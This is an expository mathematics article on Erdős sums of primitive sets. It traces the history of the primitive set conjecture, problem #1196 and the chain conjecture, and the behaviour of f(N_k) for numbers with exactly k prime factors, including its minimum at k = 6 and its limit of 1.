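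The question that became #1196 began as a possible step towards the chain conjecture. The authors offered no evidence for it, such as a partial result or an example of a set of large numbers with a sum near 1.

The typical integers between x and a much larger X suggest why the number is 1. Their Erdős sum is close to log log X. Sorting them by their number of prime factors gives at most about log log X classes, each of which is a primitive set, so the average Erdős sum of a class is at least 1 − o(1) as X grows. A bound below 1 would therefore be false, and 1 + ε is the bound that the chain conjecture requires.

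That is not a reason to believe the upper bound, and the authors' guesses in this area were not always right. In the 1966 paper they had also conjectured a stronger form of the main step in the Davenport–Erdős proof, namely that every set A of upper logarithmic density α has a member a such that the integers t with at in A have upper logarithmic density at least α. In the survey they called this conjecture "completely wrong-headed". A counterexample, for a large fixed n, is the set of integers whose number of prime factors up to n is within a small percentage of log log n. By a theorem of Paul Turán, this set has density close to 1. But if both a and at belong to it, then t has far fewer than log log n prime factors up to n, and few integers have that property.

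### Why finite chains do not join up

The survey was right to say "probably", because peeling gives a long finite chain up to each of infinitely many values of y, whereas the conjecture requires one infinite chain that is long at infinitely many y. Alexeev and colleagues point out that the finite chains for different y are unrelated, so there is no obvious way to combine them into one infinite chain. If a chain ends in d, every later term must be a multiple of d. We could peel only the multiples of d in A, but their Erdős sum up to y is at most about (log log y)/d, so the guaranteed chain may be shorter by a factor of about d.

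The 1966 proof gets around this by using looser layers, in which a member b may be a multiple of another member a as long as b/a has a prime factor that is at most a. For instance, 3 and 6 may share a layer because 6/3 = 2, but 2 and 6 may not because 6/2 = 3. Erdős's 1935 argument still applies to such layers. The sets {ay : every prime factor of y exceeds a} are disjoint for different members a of a layer, and each has density close to 1/(e^γ a log a) when a is large. The Erdős sum of a layer of large numbers is therefore at most e^γ + o(1).

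Since each layer has a bounded sum, we can discard a number of layers proportional to log log y, for suitable y, and the remaining set still has positive upper log log density. The Davenport–Erdős theorem gives an infinite chain d₁, d₂, d₃, ... in this remaining set, and we can thin out the chain so that its terms grow very fast. Each term d_(k+1) lies many layers deep, so it is the last term of a long finite chain in A in which every prime factor of the ratio between consecutive terms exceeds the smaller term.

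To join this finite chain to d_k, we keep only the terms greater than d_k. This removes at most d_k terms, which is negligible if d_(k+1) is large enough. Let e be the smallest term that we keep, and write d_(k+1) = eq. Every prime factor of q exceeds e and hence d_k, so q and d_k are coprime. Since d_k divides eq, it divides e. The finite chains therefore fit together into one infinite chain.

In ordinary primitive layers the ratios can have small prime factors, so d_k need not divide e. For example, if d_k = 4, e = 6 and d_(k+1) = 12, then 4 divides 12 but not 6. The looser layers avoid this problem, but they include all L-primitive sets, for which their bound of e^γ is essentially the best possible. A proof of #1196 would therefore not improve the constant in this construction, and Alexeev and colleagues needed a separate argument for #1217.

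### Dates and restatements

Lichtman dates the question to 1968 and cites formula (11) of the Debrecen survey, while Alexeev and colleagues call it a conjecture of 1966 and cite formula (20) of the same survey. The 1966 paper contains the chain conjecture but not the question about primitive sets. The confusion may have arisen because the 1966 paper and the survey are both called *On divisibility properties of sequences of integers*. Lichtman's formula number fits the conjecture's position between formulas (10) and (12), whereas formula (20) belongs to a different conjecture at the end of the survey. The right date is therefore 1968, the year of the colloquium, or 1970, when the proceedings appeared.

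The history of the chain conjecture contains a similar slip. Alexeev and colleagues describe the conjecture as being about sets of positive lower logarithmic density. Erdős and colleagues did write "lower" in the first sentence of their 1966 paper, but next to a formula for the upper density, and they stated the conjecture for every sequence.

Erdős repeated the question about primitive sets in a 1980 survey of combinatorial number theory and remarked that it had perhaps been neglected. Sárközy listed it as an open problem in his contribution to a 1997 volume on Erdős's mathematics, and again in the 2013 second edition. Lichtman reports little progress before his work with Pomerance on the sets N_k, published in 2019.

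## Erdős's conjecture about the primes, 1976 to 2019

In the Debrecen survey, Erdős and colleagues asked which primitive set of integers up to x has the largest sum of 1/a. They did not ask which primitive set has the largest Erdős sum. Erdős took up that question a few years later and suggested that the answer is the set of all primes:

f(A) ≤ f(N_1) = 1.6366... for every primitive set A.

This is the *primitive set conjecture*, problem #164 on Bloom's site Erdős Problems. Lichtman proved it in 2022. Before that, mathematicians had proved it for special kinds of sets and had found upper bounds a little above 1.6366.

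### The date of the conjecture

Published accounts date the conjecture to 1976, 1986 or 1988. The 1976 statement is in *Problems and Results on Combinatorial Number Theory II*, the text of a lecture Erdős gave to the Indian Mathematical Society in Bombay in December 1974. After recalling his 1935 theorem, Erdős wrote that "perhaps" the maximum of f(A) equals the sum over the primes, and that he had not been able to prove it.

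Erdős returned to the conjecture in a lecture at Limoges on 21 October 1986, which François Morain wrote up. Lichtman dates the conjecture to this lecture, which he and Pomerance had placed in 1988, perhaps because the file name of Morain's notes ends in 88. Alexeev and colleagues cite both the 1976 paper and the 1986 lecture. The conjecture goes back at least to 1974, six years after the Debrecen colloquium.

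Clark (1995), in *An upper bound of ∑ 1/(a_i log a_i) for primitive sequences*, gives a version with a cutoff: for every n > 1, the members of A up to n have a total weight of at most the sum of 1/(p log p) over the primes p ≤ n. This looks stronger but is equivalent. Let Q be the set of primes that divide at least one member of A. Pomerance (2018), in *The Erdős conjecture on primitive sets*, shows that the conjecture implies f(A) ≤ f(Q). If we add to A every prime outside Q, the set stays primitive, so

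f(A) + f(N_1) − f(Q) ≤ f(N_1).

If every member of A is at most n, then every prime in Q is too, and Clark's version follows. Letting n tend to infinity gives the original conjecture.

### A maximum and a limit

Let M(x) be the supremum of the Erdős sums of primitive sets whose members are all at least x. The primitive set conjecture is that M(2) = 1.6366..., and problem #1196 is whether M(x) has a limit of at most 1. Neither statement directly implies the other. The conjecture bounds M(x) by 1.6366... for every x, which is below e^γ but too weak for #1196. A limit of 1 would be compatible with M(2) = 1.7, since it doesn't restrict sets with small members.

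In the 1976 paper, Erdős also asked a similar pair of questions about sets in which no member is a sum of other distinct members. He reported that the reciprocals of such a set can add up to more than 2 and that the maximum is probably close to 2. He also suggested that the sum is less than log 2 + ε, where log 2 is about 0.693, if all members are large enough.

Lichtman points out that computing partial sums up to some x cannot settle the primitive set conjecture, because there are primitive sets of numbers above x with Erdős sums close to 1.

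### Dividing by the smallest prime factor

Zhang proved the conjecture in 1991 for sets whose members have at most four prime factors each, counted with repetition. For primitive sets in general, Erdős's 1935 argument had given an upper bound of 2.886 on f(A), and Robin had improved this to 2.77 in unpublished work. In *Upper bound of ∑ 1/(a_i log a_i) for primitive sequences*, Erdős and Zhang (1993) used a different method to prove that f(A) < 1.84.

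Let A_p be the set of members of A whose least prime factor is p. If p itself belongs to A, then A_p = {p}, because every other number in A_p would be a multiple of p. Otherwise each member of A_p has the form pb with b > 1, and

1/(pb log(pb)) < (1/p) · 1/(b log b).

The quotients b form a primitive set, each with one prime factor fewer than pb and none smaller than p. Suppose we already know that, in sets with fewer prime factors per member, the members with least prime factor q have a total weight of at most 1/(q log q). Then

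f(A_p) ≤ (1/p) · Σ 1/(q log q), taken over the primes q ≥ p.

The sum on the right is close to 1/log p. If it is at most 1/log p, then f(A_p) ≤ 1/(p log p), and the induction extends to members with more prime factors. Lichtman and Pomerance call a prime p with this property a *Zhang prime*. The conjecture holds for every primitive set whose members have only Zhang primes as prime factors.

| p | Sum of 1/(q log q) over primes q ≥ p | 1/log p |
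|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.637 | 1.443 |
| 3 | 0.915 | 0.910 |
| 5 | 0.612 | 0.621 |
| 7 | 0.488 | 0.514 |

Lichtman and Pomerance checked the first 10^8 primes and found that only 2 and 3 fail, 3 very narrowly. Zhang's restriction to four prime factors suits an argument of this kind because each division removes one factor, so the induction needs only a few steps.

A rough argument shows where 1.84 comes from. Let F be the supremum of f(A) over primitive sets of odd numbers. The members with least prime factor 3 contribute at most F/3. If the induction works for every prime from 5 on, the other members contribute at most 0.612. Then F ≤ F/3 + 0.612, which gives F ≤ 0.918. Erdős and Zhang's bound for primitive sets of odd numbers is 0.92, compared with 0.915 for the odd primes.

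For a general set A, take the members divisible by 2^k but not by 2^(k+1). Dividing them by 2^k leaves a primitive set of odd numbers, so their total weight is less than 0.92/2^k. Adding this up over k = 0, 1, 2, ... gives 2 · 0.92 = 1.84. (If A contains a power of 2, the quotient is 1 and we have to treat that case separately, but the total is smaller.)

### The sets N_k and other special cases

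In his second result of 1993, Zhang proved that f(N_k) < f(N_1) for every k ≥ 2, where N_k is the set of numbers with exactly k prime factors. These sets are the most obvious candidates for a larger Erdős sum than that of the primes. He proved the inequality by showing, for each prime p, that the members of N_k with least prime factor p have a total weight of at most 1/(p log p).

In a related calculation, Lichtman and Pomerance replace the weight 1/(a log a) with the larger weight 1/(a log P(a)), where P(a) is the largest prime factor of a. Each member of N_(k+1) is a member b of N_k times a prime q ≥ P(b), so its new weight is (1/b) · 1/(q log q). If P(b) is a Zhang prime, summing over the primes q ≥ P(b) gives at most 1/(b log P(b)), which is the new weight of b. For numbers whose prime factors are all Zhang primes, the total weight therefore cannot increase from N_k to N_(k+1).

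With 2 and 3 allowed, this already fails at the first step, since the new weights of N_2 add up to more than 1.638. The margin is tiny, but it means a proof of this kind must keep part of the difference between log a and log P(a).

In 2013, William Banks and Greg Martin proved another special case, that f(A) ≤ f(Q) if the reciprocals of the primes in Q add up to less than about 1.74. This covers every primitive set of numbers whose prime factors are all at most 67.

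### From 1.84 to e^γ

Clark published the bound f(A) ≤ e^γ = 1.781... in 1995, but Lichtman and Pomerance considered his brief argument incomplete. The bound holds when every member of A is composite, because then 1/(a log a) < e^γ · d(L_a) for each a in A and Erdős's argument applies. This inequality can fail for primes. For example, 1/(7 log 7) ≈ 0.0734, while e^γ · d(L_7) ≈ 0.0679.

In a paper published in 2019, Lichtman and Pomerance closed the gap for every primitive set by using the even members. If 2 belongs to A, all other members are odd, and Erdős and Zhang's bound gives f(A) < 0.92 + 0.722 = 1.642. If A contains no power of 2, they sort its members by their least odd prime factor p. The case where A contains a higher power of 2, such as 4 or 8, needs only a small adjustment.

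- If p is not in A, the odd members in this class have a total weight of less than e^γ · d(L_p). Those divisible by exactly 2^k have less than 1/2^k of that amount. Adding over all k gives less than 2e^γ · d(L_p).
- If p is in A, it is the only member in its class, because A contains no other multiple of p. Its weight is less than 1.082 · e^γ · d(L_p), since the ratio is largest for p = 7.

In both cases the class contributes less than 2e^γ · d(L_p). Half of all integers are odd, so the densities d(L_p) for odd primes p add up to 1/2, and therefore f(A) < e^γ. A prime in A may weigh up to 8.2 percent more than the basic argument allows, but A then contains none of its even multiples, which reduces the total by much more.

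For #1196 this was no progress, because Erdős's 1935 argument already gives e^γ + o(1) for sets of large numbers.

### Erdős-strong primes

The division by least prime factor suggests a stronger conjecture. Lichtman and Pomerance call a prime p *Erdős-strong* if f(A) ≤ 1/(p log p) for every primitive set A whose members all have least prime factor p. In other words, no such set has a larger Erdős sum than {p}. They conjectured that every prime is Erdős-strong. If so, adding up the inequalities f(A_p) ≤ 1/(p log p) over all primes p proves the primitive set conjecture.

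Mertens' product gives a simple sufficient condition. Suppose that p is not in A. The sets L_a for the members a of A_p are disjoint and contain only integers with least prime factor p, so their densities add up to at most d(L_p). All these members are composite, and therefore

f(A_p) < e^γ · d(L_p) = (e^γ/p) · ∏ (1 − 1/q), taken over the primes q < p.

So p is Erdős-strong if

e^γ · ∏ (1 − 1/q) ≤ 1/log p.

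Lichtman and Pomerance call primes that satisfy this inequality *Mertens primes*. The table shows the ratio of the left side to the right side, from Lichtman's calculations. The inequality holds if this ratio is at most 1.

| p | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 11 | 101 | 199 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 1.235 | 0.978 | 0.956 | 0.924 | 0.976 | 0.989 | 0.984 |

Every odd prime among the first 10^8 primes, up to 2,038,074,743, satisfies the condition, but 2 does not. For a primitive set of even numbers that does not contain 2, the argument gives f(A) < e^γ/2 ≈ 0.891, which exceeds the weight of 2, 0.721.

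Larger odd primes might also fail, but only by a little. Lichtman and Pomerance used explicit estimates for Mertens' product to show that all failures together could add at most 2.37 × 10^(−7) to the bound for a set of odd numbers. They concluded that f(A) < f(N_1) + 2.37 × 10^(−7) for every primitive set with no multiple of 8.

The number 8 comes from a short calculation. If A contains 2, all other members are odd and the bound for odd sets is enough. Otherwise, the odd members contribute at most about 0.915, those divisible by 2 but not 4 at most half of that, and those divisible by 4 but not 8 at most a quarter. These bounds add up to 1.602, which is below 1.637. Allowing numbers divisible by 8 but not 16 would add another eighth of 0.915, for a total of 1.716. A proof that 2 is Erdős-strong would have removed the restriction on multiples of 8.

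For odd sets, Lichtman and Pomerance could go much further than the first 10^8 primes by using a weaker condition. A composite number a with least prime factor p and largest prime factor q is at least pq, so log a is at least log p + log q. Keeping the term log p, they needed only that

∏ (1 − 1/r) > log p/log(pq), taken over the primes r with p ≤ r < q.

This holds for all odd primes p ≤ q up to e^(10^6), a number with more than 434,000 digits. So the conjecture is true for every primitive set built from odd primes in that range, and nobody could have found an odd counterexample by searching.

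### Prime number races

Whether the Mertens condition holds for nearly all primes depends on the same phenomena as an older question, which is whether π(x) or li(x) is larger. Here π(x) is the number of primes up to x, and li(x), the logarithmic integral, is a standard estimate for π(x) obtained by integrating 1/log t. In all computed cases beyond the smallest x, li(x) is larger, but the order reverses infinitely often. Number theorists call such a comparison a *prime number race*.

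In 1994 Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak calculated how often li(x) exceeds π(x). They assumed the Riemann hypothesis and the *linear independence hypothesis*, which says that the positive imaginary parts of the zeta function's zeros on the critical line are linearly independent over the rationals. Under these assumptions, the set of x with li(x) > π(x) has logarithmic density 0.99999973.... Youness Lamzouri later obtained the same number for the set of x at which e^γ times the product of 1 − 1/p over primes p ≤ x is less than 1/log x. Lichtman, Martin and Pomerance extended this to primes, showing under the same two hypotheses that 99.999973 percent of primes, measured logarithmically, are Mertens primes. Pomerance recalled in his 2019 lecture that he and Lichtman had not expected such a connection when they began.

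Lichtman notes that infinitely many primes fail the Mertens condition, a result that depends on no unproved hypothesis, so this method cannot prove that every odd prime is Erdős-strong. Harold Diamond and Kevin Ford had studied a similar inequality and estimated that it first fails near 1.9 × 10^215. Lichtman and Pomerance thought that the first odd prime to fail the Mertens condition might be about that size. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a prime that fails it may still be Erdős-strong.

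### How narrowly the conjecture holds

There were also reasons to suspect that the conjecture might be false. One natural approach uses the fact that f(A) is the integral of Σ a^(−t) over t from 1 to infinity. If the primes had the largest sum of a^(−t) for every t > 1, integrating would prove the conjecture at once. They do not. Let P(t) be the sum of p^(−t) over the primes. In P(t)², each product of two different primes appears twice and each square of a prime appears once, so the sum of a^(−t) over N_2 is

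(P(t)² + P(2t))/2.

As t approaches 1, P(t) grows without limit, so this expression eventually exceeds P(t). The two are equal when P(t)² − 2P(t) + P(2t) = 0, which gives

P(t) = 1 + √(1 − P(2t)).

The solution is t = 1.1403659..., where P(t) is about 1.81. Banks and Martin proved that from this value on, the primes have the largest sum among all primitive sets. For t between 1 and 1.1403, N_2 has a larger sum than the primes. A proof by integration must therefore show that, for every primitive set, the primes lose less on this interval than they gain beyond it.

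In *A generalization of primitive sets and a conjecture of Erdős*, Chan, Lichtman and Pomerance (2020) saw this failure as a sign of why the conjecture was still open. They proved it for *2-primitive* sets, in which no member divides the product of two others. For these sets, the comparison with the primes holds for all t ≥ 0.7983, which covers the whole range of integration. Any counterexample to the full conjecture would therefore have had to contain three members a, b and c such that a divides bc.

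Small changes to the weight can also make the primes lose. For h ≥ 0, consider the *translated sum*

f(A, h) = Σ 1/(a(log a + h)), taken over all members a of A.

The original conjecture is the case h = 0. In 2019 Ilias Laib, Abdallah Derbal and Rezki Mechik showed that N_2 has a larger translated sum than the primes for every h ≥ 81, and Laib later lowered this to 60. They compared partial sums directly. Lichtman (2021), in *Translated Sums of Primitive Sets*, instead used the identity

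f(A, h) = ∫ (Σ a^(−t)) · e^(−(t−1)h) dt, again from 1 to infinity.

The new factor equals 1 at t = 1 and decreases as t grows, faster when h is larger. It therefore gives more relative weight to the interval where N_2 is ahead. Lichtman found that N_2 overtakes the primes exactly when h exceeds 1.04466. Adding 1.04466 to log a is a small change, since it only replaces log a with log(2.84a). He concluded that the original conjecture, if true, was "only barely so".

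For numbers with more prime factors, the translated sum exceeds that of the primes at even smaller values of h. Lichtman's table gives a threshold of 0.982 for N_3, 0.861 for N_6 and 0.804 for N_20. His theorem gives a threshold of 0.277 for N_k as k tends to infinity, but this must be an error, because the translated sum of N_k tends to 1 for every fixed h, and at h = 0.277 the primes up to 17 already contribute more than 1. The thresholds in the table level off near 0.8035, which is also where the translated sum of the primes falls to 1. Replacing log a by log(2.24a) is therefore enough to make the analogous conjecture false.

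## Numbers with exactly k prime factors: why the limit cannot be below 1

The sets N_k, which overtake the primes when the weight changes slightly, also give the natural lower bound for problem #1196. Every member of N_k is at least 2^k, so M(x) is never below the limit of f(N_k) as k grows.

The averaging argument for typical integers shows that some classes of large numbers with the same number of prime factors have Erdős sums close to 1. It doesn't identify those classes or determine whether f(N_k) converges as k grows.

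### A predicted decrease

Banks and Martin (2013), in *Optimal primitive sets with restricted primes*, went beyond Zhang's inequality f(N_1) > f(N_k) and predicted that the sums keep falling:

f(N_1) > f(N_2) > f(N_3) > ...

They proved the corresponding inequalities for numbers whose prime factors all come from a sparse set Q of primes. Fix t > 1, and let h_k be the sum of n^(−t) over the numbers n with exactly k prime factors, all in Q, with h_0 = 1. These sums satisfy

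h_(k+1)² ≥ h_k · h_(k+2).

For k = 0, the difference h_1² − h_2 is the sum of (pq)^(−t) over pairs of different primes in Q, so it cannot be negative. For larger k, the difference also expands into products of the numbers p^(−t) with no negative coefficients. The ratio h_(k+1)/h_k therefore never increases with k, so if h_2 ≤ h_1, no later term exceeds the one before it. The inequality h_2 ≤ h_1 holds for every t > 1 if the reciprocals of the primes in Q add up to less than about 1.74. Integrating over t gives the inequalities for the Erdős sum.

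For such Q, Banks and Martin also showed that if every member of a primitive set is built from Q and has at least k prime factors, the set's Erdős sum is at most that of the numbers built from Q with exactly k. Let A be such a primitive set, and let s be a member with the fewest prime factors, m. Both A and the set of numbers built from Q with exactly m prime factors split into classes according to the greatest common divisor d of each member n with s. If d = s, the class in each set contains only s. If d is smaller, n/d has no prime factor in common with s/d, so it is built from fewer primes, and induction on the number of primes covers that class.

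For example, the theorem implies that among primitive sets built from the twin primes above 3, the set of those primes has the largest Erdős sum, whether or not there are infinitely many of them.

The argument fails for the set of all primes because the sum of 1/p diverges. When t is close to 1, h_k increases with k at first and then decreases. The prediction for N_k was therefore an extrapolation, although the next inequality in the chain turned out to be true. Bayless, Kinlaw and Klyve summed the terms up to 10^12 and bounded the rest with explicit estimates of the number of members of N_k up to x. According to Lichtman, this placed f(N_2) between 1.1416 and 1.1484 and f(N_3) between 0.657 and 1.0841, so f(N_2) > f(N_3). They could only place f(N_4) between 0.407 and 1.189.

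### Where the weight lies

The direct computation gets worse so quickly because most of the weight of N_k lies far beyond its smallest members. On the scale y = log log n, the integers have a total weight of about 1 per unit of y. The share of integers near n with exactly k prime factors is roughly e^(−y) y^(k−1)/(k−1)!, which is a Poisson probability. This suggests that

f(N_k) ≈ ∫ e^(−y) y^(k−1)/(k−1)! dy, with y running from 0 to infinity.

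The integral equals 1 for every k, since the integral of e^(−y) y^m is m!. Most of it comes from values of y within a few multiples of √k of k, so most of the weight of N_k is on numbers very roughly the size of e^(e^k). For k = 10, that is a number with 9,566 digits, while the smallest member of N_10 is 1,024. By the same estimate, about 42 percent of the weight for k = 4 is on numbers below 10^12.

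The Poisson estimate is not accurate for every y. A theorem of L. G. Sathe and Atle Selberg supplies a correction factor G(z), with z = (k − 1)/y:

G(z) = (1/Γ(1 + z)) · ∏ (1 − z/p)^(−1) (1 − 1/p)^z, taken over all primes p.

Here Γ is the gamma function. Since Γ(2) = 1 and every factor of the product equals 1 at z = 1, we have G(1) = 1, so the Poisson estimate is correct in the range where most of the weight lies.

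Lichtman and Pomerance applied this theorem to the numbers between e^(e^k) and e^(e^(k+√k)). They divided the range into about √k blocks, each of length 1 on the log log scale, and showed that each block adds at least a constant multiple of 1/√k. It follows that f(N_k) ≥ c for every k, where c > 0 is a constant, and they concluded that the limit in #1196 is positive. The averaging argument gives a stronger result about the limit, but no bound for each individual k.

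In the paper on almost primes, Lichtman found the limit itself. When y is within k^(1/2+ε) of k, the factor G differs from 1 by at most about k^(ε−1/2), and the remaining values of y contribute little. Hence

f(N_k) = 1 + O(k^(ε−1/2)) for every ε > 0.

The same method shows that, for every fixed a and q, the members of N_k that leave remainder a on division by q contribute 1/q to the sum in the limit as k grows. The even and odd members therefore contribute 1/2 each. The squarefree members contribute 6/π², or about 0.608, which is also the natural density of the squarefree numbers.

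### The computed values

To calculate f(N_k) for small k, Lichtman extended Cohen's method for the primes. Let P(t) again be the sum of p^(−t) over the primes, and let P_k(t) be the sum of n^(−t) over N_k, with P_0(t) = 1. Then f(N_k) is the integral of P_k(t) from 1 to infinity, and

k · P_k(t) = P(t) P_(k−1)(t) + P(2t) P_(k−2)(t) + ... + P(kt) P_0(t).

The recurrence holds because n^(−t) appears k times on the right for each n in N_k. It appears in the product P(jt) P_(k−j)(t) once for each prime p such that p^j divides n, so the total over all j is the number of prime factors of n, counted with multiplicity. For n = 12, it appears twice for j = 1 (from 2 and 3) and once for j = 2 (from 4), for a total of three. The recurrence expresses every P_k in terms of P, which a computer can evaluate quickly from the zeta function.

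| k | f(N_k) | Squarefree members only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.63662 | 1.63662 |
| 2 | 1.14482 | 0.89093 |
| 3 | 1.03084 | 0.71312 |
| 4 | 0.99734 | 0.65281 |
| 5 | 0.98888 | 0.62843 |
| 6 | 0.98875 | 0.61764 |
| 7 | 0.99102 | 0.61263 |
| 8 | 0.99354 | 0.61023 |
| 9 | 0.99562 | 0.60906 |
| 10 | 0.99715 | 0.60849 |
| 15 | 0.99976 | 0.60794 |
| 20 | 0.99999 | 0.60793 |

The sums decrease up to k = 6 and then increase, so the prediction is false. The change is easy to miss because f(N_5) and f(N_6) differ by only 0.00013 and the bounds of Bayless, Kinlaw and Klyve were much too wide to show it.

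Lichtman proved that f(N_6) is smaller than f(N_k) for every other k. The computation settles this up to k = 20. For larger k, he used the fact that every term in the formula for P_k is positive and dropped most of them. The remaining terms give a lower bound that increases with k and exceeds 0.991 at k = 20.

### Deriving the limit from the zeta function

The functions P_k also give the following heuristic derivation of the limit, which does not require estimating how many members N_k has up to x. Lichtman made most of its steps rigorous.

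Begin with P(t) for t close to 1, where ζ(t) is close to 1/(t − 1). In the identity log ζ(t) = P(t) + P(2t)/2 + P(3t)/3 + ..., all the terms after P(t) stay finite at t = 1, so

P(t) ≈ log(1/(t − 1)) − c', where c' = P(2)/2 + P(3)/3 + P(4)/4 + ... = 0.3157....

In the power P(t)^k, a product of k different primes appears k! times, once for each order of its factors. As a first approximation, take P_k(t) to be P(t)^k/k!. Substitute u = log(1/(t − 1)), so that t − 1 = e^(−u) and dt becomes e^(−u) du once we reverse the limits. The range from t = 1 to t = 2 corresponds to u from 0 to infinity. For large k, the part with u below c' and the part with t > 2 are both negligible. This leaves

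∫ ((u − c')^k/k!) e^(−u) du, with u running from c' to infinity.

Substituting v = u − c' turns this into e^(−c') times the integral of v^k e^(−v)/k! from 0 to infinity. This gamma integral equals 1, so the first approximation to f(N_k) is e^(−c') = 0.7293. Most of the integral comes from v near k, where t − 1 is around e^(−k), so only the behaviour of P_k(t) extremely close to t = 1 matters.

The approximation is too small because it undercounts numbers with repeated prime factors. The number 12 = 2 · 2 · 3 appears three times in P(t)³ instead of six, so dividing by 3! gives it only half its proper weight. The number 8 appears once and gets a sixth. To correct this, introduce a variable z that keeps track of the number of prime factors:

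Σ P_k(t) z^k = ∏ (1 − z p^(−t))^(−1) = exp(z P(t)) · exp(z² P(2t)/2 + z³ P(3t)/3 + ...).

The first exponential produces the terms P(t)^k/k!. In the second, set t = 1 and call the coefficient of z^m Q(m). Comparing coefficients of z^k gives

P_k(t) ≈ Σ Q(m) · P(t)^(k−m)/(k − m)!, with m running from 0 to k.

As long as k − m is large, each power of P(t) integrates to about e^(−c') as before. Hence

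f(N_k) ≈ e^(−c') · (Q(0) + Q(1) + ... + Q(k)).

As k grows, the sum in brackets tends to the value of the second exponential at z = 1, which is exp(P(2)/2 + P(3)/3 + ...) = e^(c'). The two factors cancel, so the limit is 1. The first coefficients are Q(0) = 1, Q(1) = 0, Q(2) = 0.226, Q(3) = 0.058 and Q(4) = 0.045. The estimate rises from 0.729 to 0.894 with terms up to m = 2, to 0.937 with terms up to m = 3, and to 0.969 with terms up to m = 4.

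Lichtman used this method to prove that f(N_k) is at most 1 + O(k/2^(k/2)), with an error term far smaller than k^(ε−1/2). He could not prove an equally good lower bound.

The calculation has an exact counterpart for permutations, which Gorodetsky, Lichtman and Wong (2023), in *On Erdős sums of almost primes*, worked out as an illustration. A permutation of m objects splits into cycles much as an integer splits into primes. If r(m, k) is the probability that a random permutation of m objects has exactly k cycles, then

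Σ r(m, k) u^m = (log(1/(1 − u)))^k/k!.

Dividing by u and integrating from 0 to 1 gives the sum of r(m, k)/m over all m, which is the analogue of f(N_k). Substituting u = 1 − e^(−x) turns this into the integral of x^k/(k!(e^x − 1)) from 0 to infinity, which equals ζ(k + 1). As k grows, ζ(k + 1) also tends to 1, but from above.

### Where the factor e^γ goes

Erdős's 1935 argument gives only an upper bound of e^γ + o(1) for primitive sets of large numbers, while the sums over N_k tend to 1 as k grows. For the sets N_k, we can find exactly where in the argument this gap arises.

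If an integer has at least k prime factors, the product a of its k smallest prime factors belongs to N_k, and the integer lies in L_a and in no other L_b with b in N_k. Integers with fewer than k prime factors have density 0, so the densities d(L_a) for a in N_k add up to exactly 1. The step that uses disjointness therefore loses nothing, and the whole loss comes from replacing log a by the logarithm of the largest prime factor of a. The average of (log of the largest prime factor of a)/(log a), weighted by d(L_a), must tend to e^(−γ) = 0.561...

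Gorodetsky and colleagues proved this directly, which gives another proof that f(N_k) tends to 1. Let p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ ... ≥ p_k be the prime factors of a, and let x_i = log p_(i+1)/log p_i. Then

log a/log p₁ = 1 + x₁(1 + x₂(1 + x₃(1 + ...))).

Suppose we know the smaller prime factors of a up to some large prime q. By Mertens' product theorem, the probability that the next prime factor is at least q^(1/v) is close to log q/log q^(1/v) = v. The ratio of log q to the logarithm of the next prime factor is therefore at most v with probability about v. So each x_i is nearly uniform between 0 and 1, and the ratios are nearly independent.

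If they were exactly uniform and independent, and there were infinitely many of them, the random number D = x₁(1 + x₂(1 + ...)) would have probability density e^(−γ) ρ(x). Here ρ is the Dickman function, which equals 1 from 0 to 1 and satisfies ρ'(x) = −ρ(x − 1)/x for x > 1. The average of 1/(1 + D) is then

e^(−γ) ∫ ρ(x)/(1 + x) dx = −e^(−γ) ∫ ρ'(x + 1) dx = e^(−γ) ρ(1) = e^(−γ),

with x running from 0 to infinity. This cancels the factor e^γ in Erdős's bound. The error in this proof is O(k/2^(k/4)), larger than the zeta function gives, but Gorodetsky and colleagues suggest that the argument could apply to many other primitive sets.

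### The rate of convergence and the prime 2

From the values up to k = 20, Lichtman had suspected an error of order 2^(−k). Gorodetsky and colleagues found that it is slightly larger:

f(N_k) = 1 − (c + o(1)) k²/2^k, where c = 0.0656....

The factor k² comes from powers of 2, as a rough calculation shows. Write each n in N_k as 2^j m, where m is odd and has k − j prime factors. Since log n = log m + j log 2,

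1/(n log n) ≈ 2^(−j) · (1/(m log m) − j log 2/(m log² m)).

The odd members of N_(k−j) have an Erdős sum close to 1/2, so adding the first terms over all j gives 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ..., which equals 1 with an error of order at most k/2^k.

For the second terms, we need the sum of 1/(m log² m) over the odd numbers m with i prime factors. Since 1/(m log² m) is the integral of (t − 1) m^(−t), the gamma integral now contains e^(−2u) instead of e^(−u). This produces a factor 2^(−i−1), and the sum is about d/2^(i+1) with d = 0.3787. With i = k − j, the total correction from numbers divisible by exactly 2^j is about

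2^(−j) · j log 2 · d/2^(k−j+1) = j · d log 2/2^(k+1).

The factors 2^(−j) and 2^j cancel, so numbers divisible by a high power of 2 matter as much as the others. Summing over j from 1 to k gives (d log 2/4) · k²/2^k, where d log 2/4 ≈ 0.0656. The approximation fails when m has at most about log k prime factors, but this affects only about log k values of j.

If powers of 3 replace powers of 2, the factors are 3^(−j) and 2^j, which do not cancel. The corrections then shrink like j · (2/3)^j as j grows, and their sum is only of order 1/2^k. For the odd members of N_k, the theorem of Gorodetsky and colleagues gives an Erdős sum of 1/2 plus about 0.156/2^k. For large k, the odd sums therefore decrease to 1/2, while the full sums increase to 1. Gorodetsky and colleagues expect the full sums to increase from k = 6 on, but their theorem gives no explicit bound on how large k must be.

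At k = 20, the leading term gives 1 − f(N_20) ≈ 2.5 × 10^(−5), while the computed value is 1.45 × 10^(−5). The difference is compatible with the theorem, whose relative error is of order (log k)/k.

For k from 4 to 20 and for all large k, f(N_k) is below 1, so these sets give no example of a primitive set of large numbers whose sum exceeds 1.

### The Banks–Martin conjecture

For a set Q of primes, let N_k(Q) be the set of numbers with exactly k prime factors, all in Q. The general *Banks–Martin conjecture* is that

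f(A) ≤ f(N_k(Q))

for every primitive set A of numbers built from Q with at least k prime factors each. In their 2013 paper, Banks and Martin stated two parts of this as conjectures, namely the case k = 1 for every Q and the decreasing chain for the set of all primes. They proved the general inequality for sparse Q. Lichtman attributes the full statement to them and describes it as a possible common framework for the results on primitive sets.

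The full statement is false when Q is the set of all primes. For k = 6, A = N_7 is a counterexample, because its members have at least six prime factors and f(N_7) = 0.9910 is larger than f(N_6) = 0.9888. For k = 4 and k = 5, A = N_20 is a counterexample. For k = 1, the statement holds even when Q contains 2, because it reduces to f(A) ≤ f(Q), which follows from the primitive set conjecture.

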